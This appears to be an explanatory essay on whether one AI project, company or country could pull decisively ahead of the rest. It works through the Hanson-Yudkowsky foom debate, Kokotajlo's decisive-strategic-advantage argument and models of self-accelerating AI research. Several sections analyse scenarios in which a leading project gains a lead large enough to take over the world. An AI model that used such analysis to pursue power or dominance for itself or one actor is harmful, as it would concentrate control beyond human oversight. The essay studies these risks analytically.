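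Open weights also change who pays for training. A business that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro does not need to pay to train a model of that quality, because Moonshot already has. All the users then benefit from spreading the cost, as developers did when they shared techniques in the NanoGPT speedrun. This depends on companies continuing to give their models away, and some have changed their minds. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called open AI "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Amazon has since moved towards open models with Ergo.

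Downloading a model doesn't reveal everything about how to make one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full recipe for its training data. The leading companies disclose much less. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Korinek and Vipra say that most AI companies shared their research quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition then made them more secretive. These examples don't show how many techniques companies publish and how many they withhold, and DeepSeek's detailed reports are an exception. But if the leaders publish less, followers have to rely more on hiring, guesswork and distillation.

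How quickly followers catch up also determines whether a leader can recover its costs. Suppose a company spends $5 billion developing a model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until an open model matches it and the profit disappears. A six-month lead would bring in $6 billion, enough to cover the research, but a three-month lead would bring in only $3 billion. In reality customers leave more gradually, and some stay because they prefer the product. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so a lead of a few months can evidently be profitable. If followors became much faster, the leaders would have less reason to spend billions on research, and the followers would have less to copy.

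## Could one self-improving project pull ahead of the rest?

A lead of a few months can let an AI company recover its costs, but so far no company has left its rivals far behind. Some people expect this to change once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. A project slightly ahead when this process begins might improve faster than its rivals and keep extending its lead.

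The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this online in late 2008. Their posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for very rapid self-improvement.

### UberTool

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found tools that help improve one another, much as design software helps engineers build faster computers, which then run better design software. UberTool plans to spend millions improving these tools. It may sell a few minor patents but will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

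The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better and better tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson doubted that more foresight would have saved the project. Effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that leads shrink when competitors can copy one another, share standards or depend on one another for supplies. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than some earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

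Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail. Suppose its tools make its staff 50 per cent more productive, but the staff produce only 1 per cent of the progress the company uses. The rest comes from chipmakers, universities and other outsiders. UberTool then advances only 0.5 per cent faster. If its staff produced half of the progress it used, the same tools would speed it up by 25 per cent. Perfect secrecy would not help, because UberTool does too little of the world's research itself.

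### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected AI to escape this limit. Writing and science have given people better ways to think, but the human brain has stayed much the same. He called such an unchanging part a protected level. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level, so it could improve the process it uses to find improvements. It could also take over work that UberTool has to leave to outsiders.

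He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In Enrico Fermi's reactor of 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. With k at 0.9994, it would have levelled off. For an AI, k measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If k stays constant and below one, an initial improvement of one unit eventually produces a total of

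1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 – k).

A 1 per cent improvement therefore leads to a total improvement of about 2 per cent if k is 0.5, and about 10 per cent if k is 0.9. If k is one or more, the improvements never run out. Yudkowsky's example of a low k was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A compiler might make itself 50 per cent faster by compiling its own code, but compiling that code again with the faster version would bring no further improvement.

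This argument depends on research productivity, because each improvement has to make the AI better at finding the next one. It does not depend on size, and several projects could improve rapidly at once if each had an AI with k above one.

Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would "not spread soon to the others". He said early humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes cannot easily cross between species, whereas people can copy one another's inventions. Yudkowsky replied that people could not copy an AI's improvements, since nobody can install a better thinking algorithm in a human brain. That is a good reason to expect AI to pull ahead of people, but a weaker reason to expect one AI to pull ahead of the others, because another AI might be able to run the same algorithm if its developers could obtain it.

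### One large AI or several small ones

A reader who later returned to the debate suspected that one large AI would innovate more than several smaller ones of the same total size, because the smaller ones would duplicate each other's research.

Suppose that 100 ideas seem worth testing and 10 of them will work. One unit of computing can test 10 ideas in a year, so a large project with ten units can test all 100 in a year. If ten small projects with one unit each choose ideas at random, some will test the same ones, and together they will cover only about 65.

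| Arrangement | Different discoveries made | Discoveries each project can use |
|---|---|---|
| One large project | 10 | 10 |
| Ten small projects that plan together and share results | 10 | 10 |
| Ten small projects that only share results | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ten small projects that share nothing | 6.5 | 1 |

Duplication lowers the small projects' research productivity by about a third. Secrecy hurts them much more, because a discovery that one project keeps secret improves only a tenth of the total computing. The large project can apply every discovery to all ten units, but small projects can do the same if they share their discoveries.

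The large project could even do worse. If its managers dismissed half of the ideas without testing them, it would make about 5 discoveries, which is fewer than ten independent projects would make if they shared their results. Cohen and Klepper made a similar point about the variety of approaches in an industry of small firms.

### Shulman's hardware argument

Shulman gave the debate's clearest argument based on cost spreading. He imagined a project that used emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, as researchers to find cheaper ways of running emulations. He wrote that the return on better software "scales with the hardware base".

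Suppose 100 emulated researchers take a year to find a 1 per cent saving. A project with enough hardware for 1,000 researchers can then run 10 more, who would take ten years to make up the research time spent. A project with hardware for a million can run another 10,000, who make up the time in days. Under the one-year rule, a project breaks even at 10,000 researchers. Above that size, each discovery adds more researchers than it took to find, and they can look for further savings until the easy ones run out.

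Hanson objected that even if a project can make researchers cheaply, using one itself means giving up what others would pay for its work. If an emulated researcher costs $50,000 a year to run and other companies would pay $150,000 for its work, the project gives up $150,000 by keeping it. The project will be rich, but any rich company can pay for research. Shulman replied that if only one project knew how to make such emulations, it would earn a far higher return on research than anyone else, and that selling the technology would give that advantage away.

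Both points can be true. If rivals can rent the researchers, the project's remaining advantage comes mainly from its larger hardware base. Otherwise, it can also do research that rivals cannot afford. Shulman's stronger conclusion therefore depends on secrecy as well as cost spreading.

Miller doubted that a lack of money would hold back a rival, because investors would pay for it to catch up if it could expect to profit in the long run. Shulman answered that investors would do this only if they trusted that they would be repaid and that no government would seize the technology.

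### Kokotajlo's case for a modest lead

Yudkowsky had imagined a sudden burst of progress inside one project. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even if progress was gradual and many projects took part. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not it tries. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would gain such a lead in a gradual transition at 30 per cent or more.

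He began with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. He concluded that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead had, and if it made progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

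One project may be able to pull ahead even if it can't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is the usual objection. In Kokotajlo's model, a project can do this by keeping its own discoveries secret while using the ones that others publish. In the example with 100 ideas, suppose one project has two units of computing and eight others have one each. The eight publish everything they find, and the larger project publishes nothing. The larger project can then use about 6.6 discoveries, compared with 5.7 for each of the others, even though the others together made almost three times as many discoveries as it did.

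If the eight smaller projects could shut out the larger one, the larger project would have only its own 2 discoveries, while each smaller project would have 5.7. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A large coalition would also include many people who might sell or leak its secrets to the larger project.

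He gave two reasons why a leader could keep its secrets long enough. Faster research would not speed up leaks and spying as much, because people and their institutions would still be involved. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. Projects can also survive for years without selling their discoveries, as DeepMind did while losing its parent company around $1 billion a year.

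### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused the number of ideas a leader has kept to itself with the time a follower needs to catch up.

Suppose a leader has 300 private ideas and a follower gains 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, so the follower needs three years to reach the leader's present position. Now suppose research everywhere becomes ten times faster. The table shows where they stand after several years at the new speed.

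| Conditions | Ideas the follower gains each year | Leader's private ideas | Time to reach leader's present position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 100 | 300 | 3 years |
| Ten times faster, most ideas public | 1,000 | A little over 300 | About 4 months |
| Ten times faster, all ideas private | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years |

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the follower repeats the leader's progress three years later. If most ideas are public, the leader's private stock grows slowly, and the follower can gain as many ideas in about four months. Kokotajlo estimates that at ten times the ordinary speed, a decisive lead would be three years. The leader has such a lead only if most of its progress comes from discoveries it makes itself and keeps secret.

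The mistake matters because some people still hold the view, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. If research is public, the leader can get further ahead in ideas while the time by which the others trail shrinks. Openness also matters in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses purely illustrative numbers: closed laboratories concentrate the gains, while an open ecosystem spreads them.

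Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. He guessed that a company would probably gain one if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. This depends on the company doing a large share of the world's research. Yudkowsky also used share of research to explain why UberTool would fail.

### Why wouldn't investors pool their resources?

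Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress was Kokotajlo's starting point, raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that if scale mattered enough for one project to dominate the world, investors should already have pooled their resources to get it. A project could stay small compared with the world economy and still win only if there were an enormous market failure.

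Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion a year on computing, and each has a different private technique that saves it 1 per cent. Together they save $1 billion a year. If they all used all ten techniques, they would save about $9.6 billion. Investors could therefore gain more than $8 billion a year by arranging a merger or getting the companies to license their techniques to one another. If scale could let a single project take over the world, the gain from pooling would be far greater. And if investors pooled their resources, the winning project would already be a large part of the world economy, with many owners.

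Christiano did not rule out a market failure, but thought that anyone predicting one should explain why it would happen. Some explanations are plausible. Competition law can block mergers, and governments may refuse to let their companies combine with foreign rivals. Arrow's problem with selling information could also keep a project from convincing investors that its secret techniques are valuable.

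In 2008, Yudkowsky gave an example of investors failing to put more money into a successful company. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had beaten the market for so long that luck was an unlikely explanation. Yet it had grown mostly by reinvesting its own profits, when investors could have given it hundreds of billions of dollars. The example shows that investors can miss good opportunities, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since they have now put huge sums into several competing developers.

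Christiano also argued that a project that refused to sell its technology would have less money for research than rivals that sold theirs. Another commenter suggested that the project could sell AI services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine. This would protect some secrets, although customers could still learn from the product.

Kokotajlo accepted that secretive projects might run short of money in a very fast-growing economy, because their backers would soon be poor compared with investors in companies that sold their technology. A government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy to pay for its project. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. He mainly objected to the idea that a company could do it.

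### Could one country outgrow the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. It assumes that AI and robots can eventually do nearly all work, so a country can use its output to build more of them and produce even more. If growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, an early lead widens.

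In Forethought's simple model, output Y grows from its starting level Y₀ according to

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 – kY₀t),

where t is time and k now sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01. The larger one grows at 2 per cent a year at first, and the smaller at 1 per cent.

| Years | Larger country's output compared with the smaller's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
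| 25 | 3 times |
| 40 | 6 times |
| 45 | 11 times |
| 49 | 51 times |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output after 50 years, so it can describe only a limited period. If both countries invested the same share of output in the same kind of robots, they would grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio of their sizes would not change. The larger country pulls away only if its size brings better technology or some other gain in efficiency. Cost spreading could provide that gain, but only if the smaller country cannot use the same discoveries.

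Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and could outgrow the United States. Forethought therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI raised its share as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

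Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others. For example, no country makes advanced computer chips entirely on its own. Forethought imagines a scenario in which trade suddenly ends and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would then keep its share of world output, and might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms.

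Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. American companies would want to sell AI to German manufacturers, whose workers and machines could help build new robots. Many of those robots would be in Germany, where other companies could study them. The American government could prevent this only by stopping its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies would more likely work together to exclude authoritarian countries, extending the controls they already place on AI chips.

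A country that did get far ahead might make its lead permanent by taking resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if every country could claim space resources in proportion to its output, the leader's share would stay the same.

### How fast could followers copy?

Kokotajlo disagreed that stopping the spread of technology would take such an effort. In an online discussion of the essay, headed *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that engineers would still take months or years to study and copy a new product. He also expected leaks to become rarer once AIs did the secret research, because fewer people would know the secrets. Tom Davidson, the essay's author, agreed that this would hinder human spies, but thought that published results and products on sale probably spread more technology than spying does. Davidson also asked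 why AI would speed up invention but not copying.

Suppose the leader makes 100 years of ordinary progress every year, and engineers without AI need two years to copy one of its products.

| Speed of copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human speed | 2 years | 200 ordinary years |
| 10 times faster | About 10 weeks | 20 ordinary years |
| 100 times faster | About 1 week | 2 ordinary years |

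Kokotajlo had assumed that the followers had no comparable AI, while Davidson had assumed that theirs was almost as good as the leader's. Once they noticed this difference, they agreed on much more. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could be almost 100 times faster if the followers had similar AI. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be too large to overcome if progress was fast enough. He estimated that, in a very rapid transition, such a lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were each much more capable and thought four times as fast.

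By that estimate, both secrecy and higher research productivity are important to the leader's success. Followers could still narrow the gap by renting the leader's AI. If two American companies had equally good systems, for example, they might compete to sell access to German manufacturers. German companies could then use those systems to copy other American technology, even if the United States were far ahead in AI. A single company that controlled the best AI could refuse to sell access for that purpose.

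### Could one company do it?

Forethought thinks it is conceivable but unlikely that one company would outgrow the rest of the world. A company would be better than a country at preventing sales that helped its rivals. But even with control of the best AI, the company would need more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival develops equally good AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, which is closer to Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI can do nearly all work, it ends up with about $1.7 trillion. According to a later note in the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has first gone through a burst of self-improvement.

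Other companies could also demand a share of the gains. ASML dominates the supply of machines for making the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested that if the leading AI company offered too little, ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best one. Kokotajlo replied that a vastly superhuman AI could probably get round ASML, for instance by paying its suppliers to work for the leader. His answer depends on the leader having an AI far more capable than any rival's, and cost spreading alone would not provide that advantage.

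## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Ordinary cost spreading makes production cheaper but leaves the cost of research unchanged. A carmaker that finds a better way to weld still pays its engineers as much as before to look for the next idea. When AI systems do the research, a technique that makes AI cheaper or more capable also makes the next technique cheaper to find.

Suppose the first discovery costs $1 million and each discovery makes AI 1 per cent cheaper to run. If AI does all the research, the hundredth discovery costs $370,000. But ideas usually get harder to find. If each discovery takes 2 per cent more work than the last, the hundredth costs $2.6 million when AI does the research, compared with $7.1 million when people do it. In this case, cheaper AI slows the rise in research costs but does not stop it. AI progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes AI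 cheaper by enough to outweigh the extra work the next one takes.

### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues built a model that compares these two effects. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability. A and training compute together determine C, the capabilities of AI systems. Those systems and human researchers then improve the algorithms, and Ȧ is the improvement per year.

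A affects its own improvement in two ways. The direct way is that past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through C, since better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research. Each link has an elasticity. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding the loops together gives the total. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress accelerates if

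ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate of A is Ȧ/A. If A doubles and Ȧ also doubles, algorithms improve by the same percentage each year as before.

For example, suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4 and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up research by 0.4 per cent, the total is 0.8. If it speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, the total is 1.2. Suppose also that the first doubling of A takes a year in both cases.

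| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Months taken, total of 0.8 | Months taken, total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 3.4 |
| 20th | 167 | 0.9 |

With a total of 1.2, the first ten doublings take less than six years. The formula gives infinite efficiency within eight years, so it would have to stop holding before then. With a total of 0.8, ten doublings take 20 years. If AI contributed nothing, the total would be 0.4 and ten doublings would take more than 120 years.

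In this model, even AI that can do all of the research doesn't produce an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

To apply the model to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition as a product of three factors:

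return to research × response of research to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are assumed to triple each year, which makes the return 1. The figure for inputs is based on estimates that, each year, leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

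They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Among past models, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one extra point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better. With a return of 1, improving them that much takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Progress can therefore keep accelerating itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

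The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

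Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for that period, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain and because labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent a point.

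But the gain per point may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last six points, each added 26 per cent, well above the threshold.

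The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in research inputs | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 1.5-fold rate is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs, and the tenfold rate is a recent estimate for all the software used to make a model. With the tenfold rate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough. The fivefold growth in inputs is only an illustration, but inputs may well have started growing faster. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how useful AI has become to its researchers, but it also means OpenAI is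 putting more into research to get its results.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. A company could then run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, and each software improvement would let it run even more.

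Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. This is a compromise between two estimates: studies of training found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, while the falling price of running language models suggested about every four months. They found that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. If each doubling of researchers brings more than one doubling of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, progress keeps accelerating.

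That comparison includes researchers but not the compute they use for experiments. Suppose that doubling all research inputs brings 1.5 doublings of efficiency, but labour contributes only a third of research effort. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers brings half a doubling of efficiency, well below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson examined this objection and thought companies could find ways around it. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and shorter training runs give researchers results sooner. These savings help less if experiments must become larger to be informative, as they may for techniques whose benefits depend on scale.

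### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. When σ is high, a company short of compute can compensate by having its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. When σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

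The difference becomes very large when labour is abundant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, providing 900 times as much labour. If labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed, a standard formula gives these results.

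| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as relative prices changed. In their baseline model, labour seemed able to replace compute easily. But when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, their estimate of σ was close to zero. They had little data on wages and research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

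People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, separates cheaper AI from AI that can do new kinds of work. It treats research tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one is a poor substitute for another. For example, if people must do a tenth of the work and the tasks follow one another, research can never become more than ten times as fast, however cheap AI gets. If AI learns to do most of that tenth, leaving people only a hundredth of the work, the limit rises to a hundred times. The model leaves out compute shortages, so it doesn't show whether they would stop the acceleration.

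AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage then needs almost no compute, the run still needs about half as much as before. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is a small example, since it improved one part of Gemini's training but barely shortened the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

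### Anthropic in late 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is already accelerating research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 points a year in the previous year and a half. The recent rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

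METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

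*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of AI progress comes from using more training compute, and AI has not sped that part up, so algorithms may have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also become harder to find at the faster pace, so the company needs an even larger gain to sustain that pace, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about 12-fold.

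The assessment does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still adding compute and people, and the condition concerns what would happen if it stopped. The staff's estimates also do not clearly show that each point on the index has become more valuable. Anthropic published the fourfold figure in April 2026. If its index then rose at the average rate for the year, the index gained about 14 points by October. A rise from fourfold to 12-fold over 14 points is about 8 per cent a point, close to the earlier 9 per cent. This rough calculation relies on two informal estimates, but it suggests that the total gain can grow very quickly without the gain per point rising.

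The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, read the evidence differently. In August, it noted that the coding gain reported by Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their model's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They concluded that the gain per point must have been rising.

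All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. One of their methods assumes the gain per point will keep rising at its recent rate, and gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago. Several other methods give similar dates, but many of them draw on the same year of progress at one company. All these dates would be too early if experiments soon become the main constraint.

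### Twice the compute, more than twice the output

A company can also benefit from size without any new algorithms. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* starts from the fact that a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Let T be the compute used to train the model and I the compute used to run it. Doubling I runs twice as many copies and produces twice as much work. Doubling T produces a better model, which needs less compute for the same work. The result is

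output ∝ I × T^c,

where c measures how well training compute replaces running compute. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then doubles the number of copies and makes each one twice as efficient, so output rises fourfold. With c at 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold.

A company with more users can spread the cost of a model over more people. It can also justify a larger training run, which gives each user a better model.

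The formula suggests a strong pull towards concentration. If c is 1, a company with ten times as much of both kinds of compute produces 100 times as much, while ten separate companies of the smaller size produce only ten times as much in total. The gap between the large company and a small one would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold if the small company could download a model as good as the large company's instead of training its own. It could then use its training compute to run more copies, which would narrow the gap to fivefold if it had been dividing its compute equally between training and running models. Open-weight models make this possible, although the best ones are usually a few months behind.

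Epoch AI also expects the advantage to run out. Developers can trade compute for training a model against compute for running it over a few orders of magnitude at most, and every task needs some minimum amount of compute. Producing more can also lower the price of the output, so a company that produces four times as much may not earn four times as much.

A large company can still use its income to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a wider version of their model, in which better AI earns more revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute improves AI. A gain of 9 per cent a point puts the research loop at about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so the loops through revenue would have to supply the other 0.4. These loops work more slowly, because companies need time to find customers and build data centres. They also favour companies that already have many customers.

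### When does a lead grow?

None of these models includes a rival. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one always six months behind. This table uses the two totals from the earlier example to show how many times as efficient the leader's algorithms are as the follower's.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's advantage, total of 0.8 | Leader's advantage, total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
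| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 | 1.2 times | 14 times |

Above the threshold, the same six-month lead becomes a much larger advantage, even though the follower is no further behind in time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could create large gaps this way.

To find out when the follower catches up, the model needs to include copying. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies, one of which starts with a lead in advanced AI. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both measured in logarithms. Once the initial head start has ended, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

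change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z.

If λₓ is negative, the follower closes the quality gap by copying and doing its own research, and if it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve faster than the follower can catch up. λ_z plays the same role for the gap in use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

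If λₓ is positive, the lead grows. If both λs are negative, it still grows when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Suppose each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year on its own, so both λs are –0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01. Equal gaps in quality and use then halve about every seven years, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps double about every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, two doublings turn a twofold advantage into a fourfold one and then a 16-fold one. The leader pulls away even without self-improving AI, because it learns more from wider use than the follower can copy.

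A shortage of hardware limits the leader at first, since it cannot use AI more widely without more chips. But it can spend its higher income on them. Let λ_h be the rate at which a hardware gap closes on its own, and μ the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the lead grows when

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ).

With both λs at –0.2 and μ at 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.03. If β is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.015 and the follower catches up. If β is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.045 and the follower falls further behind. In that case the shortage protects the leader, because the follower can't afford the chips it needs.

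Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower eventually caught up in only about 20 per cent of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the conditions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these cases, 96 per cent had a positive λₓ, and nearly all the rest came from reinvesting income in hardware. A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

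These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between –0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, and in all of those the lead was bound to grow. The upper limit relies on Eth and Davidson's work. Sytsma supposed that automated research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for the overall quality of AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage after others copy what they can. Together, these assumptions give a λₓ of about 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. If followers could copy everything, or had equally good automated research of their own, λₓ would be zero.

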